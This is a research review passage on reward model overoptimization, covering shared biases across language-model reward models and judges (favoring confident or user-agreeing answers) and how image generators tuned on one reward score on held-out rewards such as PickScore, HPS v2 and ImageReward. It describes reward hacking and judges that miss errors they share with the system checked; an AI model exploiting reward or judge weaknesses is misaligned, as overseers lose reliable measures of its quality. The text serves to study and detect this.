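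Two other studies are more favorable to ensembles with shared pretraining. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. They combined the scores by taking the lowest of the five or subtracting a penalty for disagreement. This eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, even with up to 12,500 candidates and a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong. Reinforcement learning also required a small drift penalty. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one shared backbone three small output layers, or heads, and used the lowest of the three scores. This did about as well as three separate reward models and took less memory and training time.

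Neither result shows that shared pretraining is harmless. Both studies used a larger gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues did, so any error it shared with the smaller models counted as correct. Ahmed and colleagues also did not test an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Their three full reward models started from the same language model as the version with three heads, and the gold model belonged to the same OPT family. They found that separate copies of one pretrained network add little over separate heads, which is compatible with most of the error lying in the pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained on human votes, reached more negative conclusions than Coste and colleagues.

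### Biases that persist across reward models

Later work has looked for the sources of these shared mistakes. Some of the error is clearly not shared, even between models with the same backbone. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained identically on one Gemma backbone disagreed substantially on the same answers. But the backbone also has a lasting effect. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on Llama and Gemma, two families of open language models, with the same preference data and settings. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing.

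In a separate test of data quantity, overcoming most of the difference took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that wasn't enough for reward models built on Qwen, a third family. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 pairs in two reward models another team had trained by a different method, though Christian and colleagues caution that the method may have preserved the bias. PickScore and HPS v2 each learned from more than half a million judgements, but the threshold for two small language models is weak evidence of how much of CLIP's influence remains in either scorer.

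Changing the backbone removes some shared biases and leaves others. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models built on Llama, Qwen and DeBERTa. The DeBERTa model favored long answers to school mathematics problems, while several newer models penalized them, even scoring a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. A judge from one group could therefore detect a generator that had learned to exploit the other group's length bias.

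All five reward models, however, scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. All five also gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. On questions they had answered correctly without a hint, they still endorsed a wrong answer suggested by the user 24% to 63% of the time. No pairing of these models would reliably catch a system that had learned to sound certain or to agree with its user.

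Preference data may also be a source of shared error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced biases in reward models and language model judges to the training data of widely used reward models. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and across all the biases they contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, two judges from different companies, agreed 89% of the time on whether a summary was supported by its article, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two judges rely on similar features. He recommends that researchers working on reward models and evaluation metrics share methods but keep the models and metrics separate, since any stand-in for human preference is likely to diverge from it on unusual inputs.

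Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the broadest measurement in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that two accurate models wouldn't look alike just because both were right. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Errors were more alike when models came from the same company and, in a second dataset, when they had the same architecture. More accurate models had more similar errors even after allowing for those factors, so choosing the most accurate judge may mean choosing one that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

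Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to grade the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The inflation was often greatest for models from the judge's own company. The researchers recommend using known correct answers to measure each judge's error rate on each model. For image rewards, the nearest equivalent to those answers is human votes on the tuned generator's pictures.

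## Training on PickScore and testing on HPS v2

In 2023, Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on PickScore and then scored its images with HPS v2, a check they called "reward generalization". Both rewards are fine-tuned copies of OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. Clark and colleagues mention this in an appendix but don't consider it when they interpret the result, and they report no human votes on the tuned images.

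### Sending the gradient through the last steps

Their method, Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), adjusts the generator's weights θ to raise the expected score of the finished image:

J(θ) = E[ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

Here c is the prompt, x_T the starting noise and r the training reward. Each training step generates an image in 50 denoising steps and passes the reward's gradient back through the last K of them. The program treats the noisy image entering those K steps as a constant, so no gradient reaches the earlier steps.

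DRaFT-1 passes the gradient through only the final denoising step. DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") does the same, but it makes two copies of the finished image with a little noise added back, denoises each, and adds up the gradients. It uses about 10% more computation and learns roughly twice as fast. Although the gradient passes through one step, the adjusted weights act in all 50, so the whole picture changes. When Clark and colleagues used the new weights only for the last few steps, the images barely differed from the originals.

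With equal numbers of training steps, the shortened gradient (K = 1) reached an HPS v2 score of 0.3467, while the full gradient (K = 50) reached only 0.3033. Clark and colleagues suspect that the full gradient did worse because it grows explosively over long chains. *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which fits DRaFT and similar methods into one framework, describes the full gradient as unbiased and the shortened one as a compromise to save memory.

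### A transfer ratio of about a fifth

The HPS v2 benchmark averages scores over four groups of prompts: animation, concept art, paintings and photographs. Clark and colleagues tuned on HPS v2 with the benchmark's own training prompts, on HPS v2 with Pick-a-Pic prompts, and on PickScore.

| Tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average HPS v2 score | Gain over base model | Share of the direct gain |
|---|---|---|---|
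| None | 0.2695 | | |
| DRaFT-1 on HPS v2 | 0.3467 | 0.0772 | 100% |
| DRaFT-1 on HPS v2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3332 | 0.0637 | 83% |
| DRaFT-1 on PickScore | 0.2875 | 0.0180 | 23% |
| DRaFT-LV on HPS v2 | 0.3536 | 0.0841 | 100% |
| DRaFT-LV on HPS v2, Pick-a-Pic prompts | 0.3349 | 0.0654 | 78% |
| DRaFT-LV on PickScore | 0.2870 | 0.0175 | 21% |

Tuning DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised its HPS v2 score by 0.0180, compared with 0.0772 from tuning on HPS v2 itself, a transfer ratio of about 23%. For DRaFT-LV, the gains were 0.0175 and 0.0841, a ratio of about 21%. Changing the training prompts reduced the gain by about a fifth, and changing the reward reduced it by nearly four-fifths. Clark and colleagues describe the gains as transferring "well" across prompts and "fairly well" across rewards.

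With DRaFT-1, the ratio is 23% or 24% in each of the four groups of prompts. With DRaFT-LV, it is 19% or 20% for animation, concept art and paintings, and 26% for photographs. DRaFT-LV, the more efficient method, raised the direct score by another 0.0069 but slightly lowered the transferred score, so the extra optimization produced no improvement common to HPS v2 and PickScore.

A fifth is still enough to reorder a leaderboard. The same table includes seven other generators, none tuned with DRaFT. The best of them, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, scores 0.2786, and SDXL Base 0.9, a much newer model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, scores 0.2773. Before tuning, Stable Diffusion 1.4 ties with DALL-E 2 for fifth place, 0.0091 behind Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Tuning on PickScore adds about twice that and puts it first, although HPS v2 played no part in the optimization. If the ranking measured image quality,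 a few hours of tuning would have made an old model better than SDXL, but the experiment included no human evaluation to test this.

### Two ways to read the transferred gain

The ratio is good evidence that PickScore and HPS v2 differ. If training on votes had barely changed OpenCLIP, the two rewards would be nearly identical, and tuning on either should have raised HPS v2 by about the same amount. Training on separate sets of votes evidently made them differ somewhat, so the HPS v2 score could have stayed flat or fallen after tuning on PickScore.

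The ratio may be low partly because its denominator, the direct gain, is inflated. Direct tuning raised HPS v2 by 0.0772, while the whole spread among the eight untuned generators, from GLIDE at 0.2355 to Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, is 0.0431. It is hard to believe that tuning improved the pictures by nearly twice the difference between the worst and best of those models. A good part of the direct gain probably comes from errors specific to HPS v2, which tuning can exploit and which PickScore would have no reason to share. The table also doesn't report how much tuning on PickScore raised PickScore, so the two runs may differ in how strongly they optimized their rewards.

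The 0.0180 gain that transferred to HPS v2 doesn't show that the images improved, because errors shared by PickScore and HPS v2 could have produced all of it.

The only other evidence in the paper is what Clark and colleagues saw by eye, and it is mixed. In a training run twice as long, they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a weighted mix of PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic score. For the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", the tuned model almost always drew what the prompt described, while the base model did so less than half the time, which looks like real improvement. But the tuned model sometimes produced detailed pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Tuning on HPS v2 alone tended to make images more colorful and less photorealistic. People may well prefer detailed, colorful images on average. If so, both rewards would learn to favor them, and both would be wrong on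 the same prompts, those that call for something plain.

The paper also shows unselected samples from two DRaFT-1 models, one tuned only on HPS v2 and the other only on PickScore. Clark and colleagues describe both as overfit to their rewards, with less diversity and less photorealism. The PickScore model matches the recipe that raised the HPS v2 score by 0.0180. If the samples came from the model that achieved that gain, its held-out score rose even though Clark and colleagues judged its images less diverse and less photorealistic.

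Neither reward could have measured the loss of variety, because each scores one image at a time. A generator that makes nearly the same attractive image for every starting noise keeps a high average score. In a smaller experiment with the aesthetic predictor as the training reward, the generator first improved and then began producing very similar images. Randomly disabling as much as 95% of the predictor during training did not prevent this.

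Another reason to doubt the shared part is that PickScore and HPS v2 both began as CLIP similarity, a measure of how closely CLIP's image and text vectors agree. When Clark and colleagues tuned directly on CLIP similarity, the similarity rose but the images got worse after many training steps. Fine-tuning on votes may have corrected some of this weakness in each reward, but any that remained in both could raise their scores together.

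### PickScore as a gauge of overoptimization

Clark and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, tuning on HPS v2 with DRaFT-LV. Because DRaFT can produce images that score highly but look worse, they used PickScore as an "approximate quantitative measure for over-optimization" to find which of three remedies best limits this problem.

LoRA scaling relies on the way DRaFT stores what it learns. Each adjusted layer keeps its original weights W₀ and adds a small learned correction BA, so its output for an input x is W₀x + αBAx. Training uses α = 1, and setting α lower afterwards moves the generator back toward the original. Early stopping uses versions of the model saved earlier in training. KL regularization adds a penalty during training,

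β ‖ε_tuned − ε_original‖²

where each ε is the noise that the network predicts at the last denoising step. The first two remedies give a whole range of tuning strengths from one training run. The penalty requires a new run for every value of β.

The comparison plots PickScore against HPS v2 for each remedy. HPS v2 runs from about 0.27 to 0.35, nearly the full range between the untuned and fully tuned generators. A remedy is better if it has a higher PickScore at the same HPS v2 score. Clark and colleagues found LoRA scaling more effective than early stopping and the KL penalty, which language model developers commonly use. In their discussion, they don't give an HPS v2 score above which PickScore falls. They set α to 0.75 for the sample images from the mixed-reward model.

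This use of PickScore is sounder than the leaderboard reading, but it has limits. Suppose two remedies reach the same HPS v2 score and one has a higher PickScore. Unless PickScore's private error has changed, that generator has gained more from true quality and shared error combined, and less from errors found only in HPS v2. PickScore can therefore help detect a generator that exploits HPS v2's private errors. But it can't separate true quality from shared error, so a remedy that preserved the oversaturated colors both rewards overrate would look better in this comparison.

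*Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) again uses HPS v2 and PickScore as its two reward models. It compares ways to restrain DRaFT-1, including a KL penalty, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL.

### Later runs of DRaFT

Two papers repeat DRaFT-LV with HPS v2 as the training reward and PickScore held out. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline on three recent generators, and *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) uses it on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both papers tune only on HPS v2 in these comparisons, so the transfer ratio can't be calculated without a PickScore gain from direct training.

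The gap between two PickScores still implies a predicted preference, and the last column gives the predicted preference for the average gap. Scores near 22 already include the multiplier T, since a cosine can't exceed 1.

| Generator and test prompts | HPS v2.1 before and after | PickScore before and after | Predicted share preferring the tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPD v2 | 0.2881, 0.3818 | 22.50, 23.35 | 70% |
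| FLUX.1-dev, HPD v2 | 0.3016, 0.3900 | 22.59, 23.63 | 74% |
| FLUX.2-Klein-base, HPD v2 | 0.2873, 0.4233 | 22.32, 23.63 | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPD v2 | 0.2357, 0.2687 | 20.55, 20.67 | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, DrawBench | 0.2402, 0.2559 | 21.02, 20.96 | 49% |

PickScore rises a lot on the three newer generators. For FLUX.1-dev, Wang and colleagues also ran GenEval, which doesn't depend on a preference model and tests whether images contain the objects, counts, colors and positions named in the prompt. DRaFT-LV raised the overall GenEval score from 63.25 to 68.31 and accuracy on prompts with two objects from 76.52 to 86.36. So at least some of the gain from tuning on HPS v2 is better prompt-following, though GenEval doesn't measure whether the images look better or more natural.

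The results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are less clear. On DrawBench, a separate set of test prompts, PickScore fell slightly while HPS v2.1 rose, which Kim and Sim call mild reward hacking. A fall in a reward so closely related to the training reward is stronger evidence than a rise, but this fall was so small that the predicted preference for the tuned images is still about 50%. ImageReward, which has a different backbone, rose from −0.147 to −0.062 on the same prompts. AlignProp, another method that sends reward gradients through the denoising steps, gives a clearer case. On the HPD v2 prompts, it raised HPS v2.1 from 0.2357 to 0.2493 and lowered PickScore from 20.55 to 20.21, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 42% for the tuned images. ImageReward rose again, from −0.069 to 0.032.

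Kim and Sim also measured the sharpness of the reward during DRaFT tuning on HPS v2, meaning how far the score drops under the worst possible tiny change to the image's pixels. As sharpness increased, PickScore fell (a correlation of −0.80) and so did ImageReward (−0.67). They treat both as stand-ins for human preference, which they say makes sense only if the reward models have complementary weaknesses, so that one compensates for the other. PickScore is less certain to meet that condition than ImageReward, because it started from the same weights as HPS v2.

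*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) also suggests that HPS v2 and many other reward models may share biases. Its experiments were on inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of a picture. The researchers used different reward models to build preference data and trained a generator on each set. When public reward models did the scoring, the generator trained on HPS v2's choices beat most of the others. GPT-4's judgments agreed for one base generator, FLUX.1 Fill, but for the other, BrushNet, they put the generator trained on PickScore's choices well ahead.

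## Optimizing some rewards and leaving one out

Clark and colleagues tested one held-out reward against one training reward. In *ReNO*, Eyring and colleagues optimized four rewards together, then left out each in turn and measured how much its score rose when they optimized only the other three.

### One objective from four rewards

For each prompt, ReNO adjusts the starting noise ε to raise

0.01 K(ε) + ImageReward + 5 × HPS v2.1 + 0.05 × PickScore + CLIPScore

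Of the images made over the 50 rounds, it keeps the one with the highest combined reward. The first term is

K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

where d is the number of values in the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length as a vector. K is largest when the length is √(d − 1), which is close to the typical length of random noise. It restricts the length of the noise but not its pattern, so the search can still reach noise that random sampling would almost never produce.

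The four weights compensate for the rewards' different ranges. Most PickScores fall between 20 and 30, and most HPS v2 scores between 0.2 and 0.4. When every range is rescaled to between 0 and 1, the weights become 4 for ImageReward, 1 each for HPS v2.1 and CLIPScore, and 0.5 for PickScore. ImageReward therefore counts for more than the other three combined. It is also the only one not built on OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, which Eyring and colleagues also chose for CLIPScore.

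### What happens to the omitted reward

The leave-one-out test uses Parti-Prompts, a collection of more than 1,600 complex prompts, and three one-step generators. Each cell below gives the omitted reward's average before and after optimization, followed by the share of images for which it rose.

| Omitted reward | PixArt-α DMD | SD-Turbo | SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.332 to 0.386; 95.1% | 0.353 to 0.386; 80.4% | 0.360 to 0.379; 74.2% |
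| PickScore | 22.235 to 23.788; 97.6% | 22.028 to 23.232; 91.1% | 22.505 to 23.185; 82.3% |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.281 to 0.324; 97.7% | 0.266 to 0.310; 94.7% | 0.280 to 0.310; 93.4% |
| ImageReward | 0.896 to 1.367; 88.7% | 0.552 to 1.243; 90.3% | 0.920 to 1.270; 81.0% |

An image made from fresh random noise would beat the original about half the time, but here the optimized image wins more than 80% of the time in 11 of the 12 cases. Eyring and colleagues conclude that most of the images really improved, because rewards with different encoders (CLIP and BLIP) and different training data all rose. They add that CLIPScore and ImageReward seem less correlated with the rest, possibly because HPS v2 and PickScore have similar backbones.

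The ImageReward row is the best evidence that the gain is real. When ImageReward is left out of the objective, every remaining reward uses ViT-H/14, yet the ImageReward score still rises on 81% to 90% of images. Errors specific to that encoder can't easily explain this, though tastes shared by all three sets of voters could explain part of it.

The backbone explanation is weaker. CLIPScore also uses ViT-H/14, but on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo it rises on fewer images than any other omitted reward. ImageReward has a different encoder, yet it rises on 90.3% of SD-Turbo images, close to PickScore's 91.1%. The order also changes between generators. On PixArt-α DMD, ImageReward rises on the fewest images, while CLIPScore rises on 95.1%.

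The weights also make it unlikely that PickScore alone produces the rise in HPS v2.1 when it is omitted. PickScore then supplies 0.5 of the remaining 5.5 units of rescaled weight, or about 9%, and most of the rest belongs to ImageReward. Yet for all three generators, HPS v2.1 rises on a larger share of images than any other reward does when omitted. The weights are only a rough guide to how strongly each reward affects the noise.

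HPS v2.1, PickScore and ImageReward were all trained on human votes, and CLIPScore was not. Removing an ugly artifact from an image can win it more votes without making it match its caption any better. This difference in training fits the SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo results better than the encoder does, but the three vote-trained rewards could agree either because the images improved or because the rewards overrate the same things. Separating the effect of the encoder from that of the votes would require reward models trained on the same votes with different encoders.

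In a test with 50 prompts from each of three categories, optimizing CLIPScore alone on SD-Turbo raised it from 0.362 to 0.483, a gain of 0.121. When CLIPScore was left out of the optimized rewards, it rose by 0.033, or 27% as much. This comparison is rough because the two tests used different prompts.

The omitted rewards are also a poor guide to which generator is best. After optimization with one reward left out, PixArt-α DMD scores highest of the three generators on the omitted reward when it is PickScore, HPS v2.1 or ImageReward, and ties for highest when it is CLIPScore. When all four rewards are optimized, however, it has the lowest GenEval score, 0.59 against 0.62 for SD-Turbo and 0.65 for SDXL-Turbo. Eyring and colleagues note this mismatch.

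### The aesthetic score can fall

Eyring and colleagues also tried every combination of the four rewards on SD-Turbo and scored the results with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which was in none of the objectives. The other columns are scores from T2I-CompBench, rounded to three decimals. This benchmark checks, among other things, whether colors, shapes and textures end up on the right objects.

| Rewards optimized | Color | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic score |
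|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIPScore | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPS v2.1 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| CLIPScore, HPS v2.1 | 0.669 | 0.566 | 0.698 | 5.714 |
| CLIPScore, ImageReward | 0.775 | 0.622 | 0.742 | 5.579 |
| HPS v2.1, ImageReward | 0.771 | 0.623 | 0.752 | 5.692 |
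| PickScore, CLIPScore | 0.661 | 0.550 | 0.674 | 5.615 |
| PickScore, HPS v2.1 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.677 | 5.776 |
| PickScore, ImageReward | 0.780 | 0.630 | 0.735 | 5.662 |
| CLIPScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward | 0.774 | 0.624 | 0.752 | 5.677 |
| PickScore, CLIPScore, HPS v2.1 | 0.689 | 0.560 | 0.701 | 5.733 |
| PickScore, CLIPScore, ImageReward | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.751 | 5.620 |
| PickScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward | 0.778 | 0.630 | 0.746 | 5.713 |
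| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

Optimizing one reward does not always raise the others. Optimizing CLIPScore alone lowers the aesthetic score from 5.647 to 5.475, and optimizing ImageReward alone lowers it to 5.611, while optimizing PickScore or HPS v2.1 alone raises it. Adding CLIPScore to any set of the other rewards also lowers the aesthetic score, and adding either HPS v2.1 or PickScore to any set raises it.

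HPS v2.1 gives the largest rise of any single reward, which fits how well the aesthetic predictor did on HPS v2's training votes.

ImageReward accounts for most of the gain in prompt-following. Every combination that includes it scores at least 0.77 on color, while all the others score below 0.69. The other three rewards add little to prompt-following and mainly bring the aesthetic score back above its starting value.

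Eyring and colleagues briefly tried optimizing the aesthetic predictor too. The score went up, but the images didn't always look better. They suspect that the predictor is easier to exploit because it ignores the prompt.

### Detectors, question answering and human votes

ImageReward's lead on color, shape and texture calls for caution. T2I-CompBench measures all three with BLIP-VQA, a version of BLIP that answers questions about a picture, and ImageReward is also built on BLIP. The two models could therefore make some of the same mistakes, such as misjudging which object is red.

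GenEval is a cleaner check because it uses an object detector with an unrelated backbone. Optimizing all four rewards raises SD-Turbo's average GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.62. Accuracy rises from 0.51 to 0.82 on prompts with two objects and from 0.38 to 0.60 on counting. These gains are too large to dismiss as reward hacking, though accuracy on position stays poor, at 0.12.

Eyring and colleagues also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk with about 1,000 of the Parti-Prompts, in which an average of 495 people judged each pair of models. Participants preferred images from the optimized SD-Turbo to those from the original 77% of the time. The optimized model also won more than 60% of comparisons with SDXL, a larger generator that takes 50 steps. Participants reported a bigger improvement in looks than in faithfulness to the prompt, although the aesthetic predictor's score had risen by only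 0.057 on T2I-CompBench.

PickScore came close to the human result. When it was left out of the objective, it rose by 1.204 on SD-Turbo, which implies that 77% of people would prefer the new image. The agreement may be partly luck, because the voters saw images optimized on all four rewards, including PickScore. Nobody voted on the leave-one-out images or on those optimized for a single reward. The study confirms that the full method improves weak one-step generators, but it doesn't show how much of each omitted reward's rise was real. None of these checks recorded which kinds of people the images showed.

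### Searching with one scorer and testing with others

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) reports the direct gains missing from the ReNO ablation. Its method searches over starting noise for FLUX.1-dev on the 200 DrawBench prompts, with a budget equivalent to 96 images per prompt, and keeps the image that scores highest on one scorer. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that can read images, then grades the result out of 100.

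| Scorer used to choose | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by CLIPScore raises ImageReward by 0.25, compared with 0.61 for choosing by ImageReward itself, a transfer ratio of 41%. In the other direction the ratio is about 27%. Between CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor, the ratios are about −18% and −19%, so choosing by either one lowers the other's score. Those two scorers both use a CLIP ViT-L encoder, while ImageReward uses BLIP, so what a scorer was trained to measure matters more here than its encoder.

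The shared encoder may still be a problem. CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor could wrongly score the same pictures, but any shared error is hidden because they measure different things. The Gemini grade rises in every row, including the two where one of the other scores falls. A fall in CLIPScore after choosing pictures by their looks may only show that CLIPScore doesn't measure looks.

The same paper shows that ImageReward's advantage over CLIPScore does not come only from sharing a backbone with the judge, BLIP-VQA. On T2I-CompBench, choosing images with ImageReward also works better than choosing them with CLIPScore on the tests of spatial position and object counts, which an object detector scores. The position score rises from 0.2429 to 0.3151 with ImageReward and to 0.2988 with CLIPScore.

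Other searches show similar conflicts. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which uses different scorers to pick the best of 195 images, warns that optimizing one metric can degrade another. In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong when the same model both selects and evaluates images. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", ImageReward selected a picture containing a banana, and that picture had the highest ImageReward score of all the chosen images.

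Rawal and colleagues also compared ReNO with best-of-n at equal running time on FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step generator. After 20 seconds, ReNO scored 0.720 on GenAI-Bench, a set of test prompts, and best-of-n scored 0.726. ReNO's large gains on weak one-step generators may not carry over to a stronger one.

### When every reward goes into the objective

Combining rewards makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but each reward added to the objective leaves one fewer for testing. When ReNO used all four of its rewards, the aesthetic predictor was the only one of the five common scores left to test with. The 2025 noise-search paper used Gemini as a neutral judge, partly because its combined scorer included all three of its reward models. When it applied the combined scorer to a tuned version of SDXL, with PickScore in place of ImageReward, it reported only the three scores it had searched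 on.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* is a larger example from 2026. It tunes the weights of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards: CLIP, HPS v2, and two newer models called ICT and HP. For each prompt, it generates 50 images and finds the ones that no other image beats on every reward. These form the Pareto frontier, and training moves the generator's scores toward it instead of toward one target for all prompts. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for signs of reward hacking. Based on these checks, training dropped HPS v2 at step 200, after the images became oversaturated and striped, and CLIP at step 600, leaving only ICT and HP.

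Three common scores were left for testing.

| Tuning | HPS v2 | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2856 | 22.7435 | 1.1499 | 6.2766 |
| HPS v2 only | 0.2994 | 22.6896 | 1.1793 | 6.3437 |
| Four rewards, equal weights | 0.2958 | 22.6895 | 1.1464 | 6.2839 |
| Pareto method | 0.2929 | 22.8160 | 1.1808 | 6.3588 |

Tuning on HPS v2 alone slightly lowered PickScore, although the two started from the same network. It raised ImageReward, which has a different backbone. The paper also tried three other weightings of the four rewards, and PickScore fell with each. Tuning on CLIP alone lowered HPS v2, a fine-tuned CLIP model, by 2.78% after 400 steps, although HPS v2 had barely changed in the first 200. So optimizing one reward can lower another with a related encoder if optimization continues long enough.

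The Pareto method raises all three held-out scores, but PickScore's rise of 0.07 implies that only 52% of people would prefer the new images to the untuned generator's. Ten annotators compared images for 300 DiffusionDB prompts and preferred the new ones 76% of the time. The two figures come from different prompts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but PickScore seems not to have reflected most of the improvement that people saw.

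The three held-out scores are also not equally independent of the training. The 5,000 training prompts came from a subset of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, and the aesthetic score tends to rise with HPS v2 anyway. ImageReward is the most independent of the three, but it rose by almost the same amount when the generator was tuned on HPS v2 alone, the reward that GPT-4o had removed for damaging the images.

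## Reward scores beside human votes

Xu and colleagues asked people to judge images that had been optimized for one reward and scored by another, which neither Clark and colleagues nor Eyring and colleagues did. The comparison is in an appendix to the 2023 paper that introduced ImageReward. They optimized Stable Diffusion 1.4 separately for PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, the CLIP-based predecessor of HPS v2. They then scored all the images with ImageReward and had annotators rank them.

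### Three rewards, two methods

Xu and colleagues optimized each reward by best-of-n sampling with 64 images per prompt and by ReFL, which here picks a random step from the last ten of 40. They chose that range by tracking ImageReward scores during denoising. Every image scored low up to step 15, and the scores separated good images from bad only from about step 30. They therefore designed the recipe around ImageReward, and they don't say whether they changed the strength of the reward term for PickScore and HPS, whose scores have different ranges.

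The prompts came from real users in DiffusionDB and from a multi-task benchmark of prompts written to be difficult. For each prompt, annotators ranked the images produced by the base model and the six optimized versions. A version's win rate is the share of its comparisons with the base model that it won.

| Images | ImageReward, real prompts | Human win rate | ImageReward, benchmark | Human win rate |
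|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1058 | | 0.1859 | |
| Best of 64, HPS | 0.6274 | 67.24% | 0.6788 | 69.15% |
| Best of 64, PickScore | 0.7033 | 72.16% | 0.7579 | 72.73% |
| Best of 64, ImageReward | 1.3374 | 73.33% | 1.4098 | 74.42% |
| ReFL, HPS | 0.4749 | 52.86% | 0.4646 | 52.86% |
| ReFL, PickScore | 0.4618 | 56.91% | 0.4908 | 55.09% |
| ReFL, ImageReward | 0.6072 | 58.38% | 0.4822 | 58.67% |

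Xu and colleagues don't say how many rankings they collected, but their win counts allow a rough estimate. Each ranking of seven images compares 21 pairs, so the 3,679 wins on real prompts imply about 175 rankings if there were no ties, or nearer 200 with a few ties in each. The standard error of a win rate is then three or four percentage points, so small gaps in the table mean little.

### High transfer between different backbones

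On real prompts, choosing images by ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by 1.23. Choosing by PickScore raised it by 0.60 and choosing by HPS raised it by 0.52, which are 49% and 42% of that gain. With ReFL, these transfer ratios were 71% for PickScore and 74% for HPS. ImageReward has a different backbone from the other two, so a different backbone doesn't guarantee low transfer. DRaFT's ratio was only about a fifth, even though PickScore and HPS v2 started from the same weights.

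For best of 64, the transfer ratio approximately equals the correlation between the two rewards, provided the scores for one prompt's images are roughly normal. The image with the highest PickScore out of 64 lies on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean PickScore. Its ImageReward score lies on average above the mean ImageReward by 2.3 standard deviations times the correlation, while choosing by ImageReward directly gives the full 2.3. The ratio is about 0.49 for PickScore and ImageReward across Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for one prompt.

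The ReFL ratios are harder to interpret. Tuning on ImageReward raised the ImageReward score by only 0.50, so the denominator is small. ReFL also includes ordinary training on LAION images, and if that training alone raises the ImageReward score, the gain appears whichever reward is in the objective. Xu and colleagues report no run that uses the LAION training without a reward.

### What the annotators preferred

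ImageReward scores its own selections from the 64 images at 1.34 and PickScore's at 0.70. People preferred the two sets to the base model's images almost equally often, 73.33% of the time for ImageReward's selections and 72.16% for PickScore's. Most of ImageReward's lead on its own score therefore comes from using the same model to select and score the images. ImageReward is somewhat further ahead in the full win counts, which include comparisons among the optimized versions, with 676 wins to PickScore's 620.

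Another test in the paper helps explain the near tie. For 371 other prompts with eight images each, annotators marked the best image. HPS ranked that image first 39.89% of the time, ImageReward 39.62% and PickScore 38.27%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Best-of-n sampling depends on this ability, and the three rewards are about equally good at it. ImageReward more often ranked the best image in its top four, 90.84% of the time against about 84% for the other two. It also predicts preferences between ordinary pairs better, although the gap was only 65.1% to 61.6% when Su and colleagues later tested both on ImageReward's data.

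The ReFL results are the clearest reason for caution about held-out scores. Tuning on HPS more than quadrupled the ImageReward score on real prompts, from 0.1058 to 0.4749, even though the two reward models have different backbones. People preferred the tuned images only 52.86% of the time, which is within one standard error of no improvement. ImageReward also ranks the HPS-tuned model above the PickScore-tuned one, but the PickScore-tuned model won more human votes, 56.91% to 52.86%. That gap in votes is only about one standard error, so the reversal is suggestive at most.

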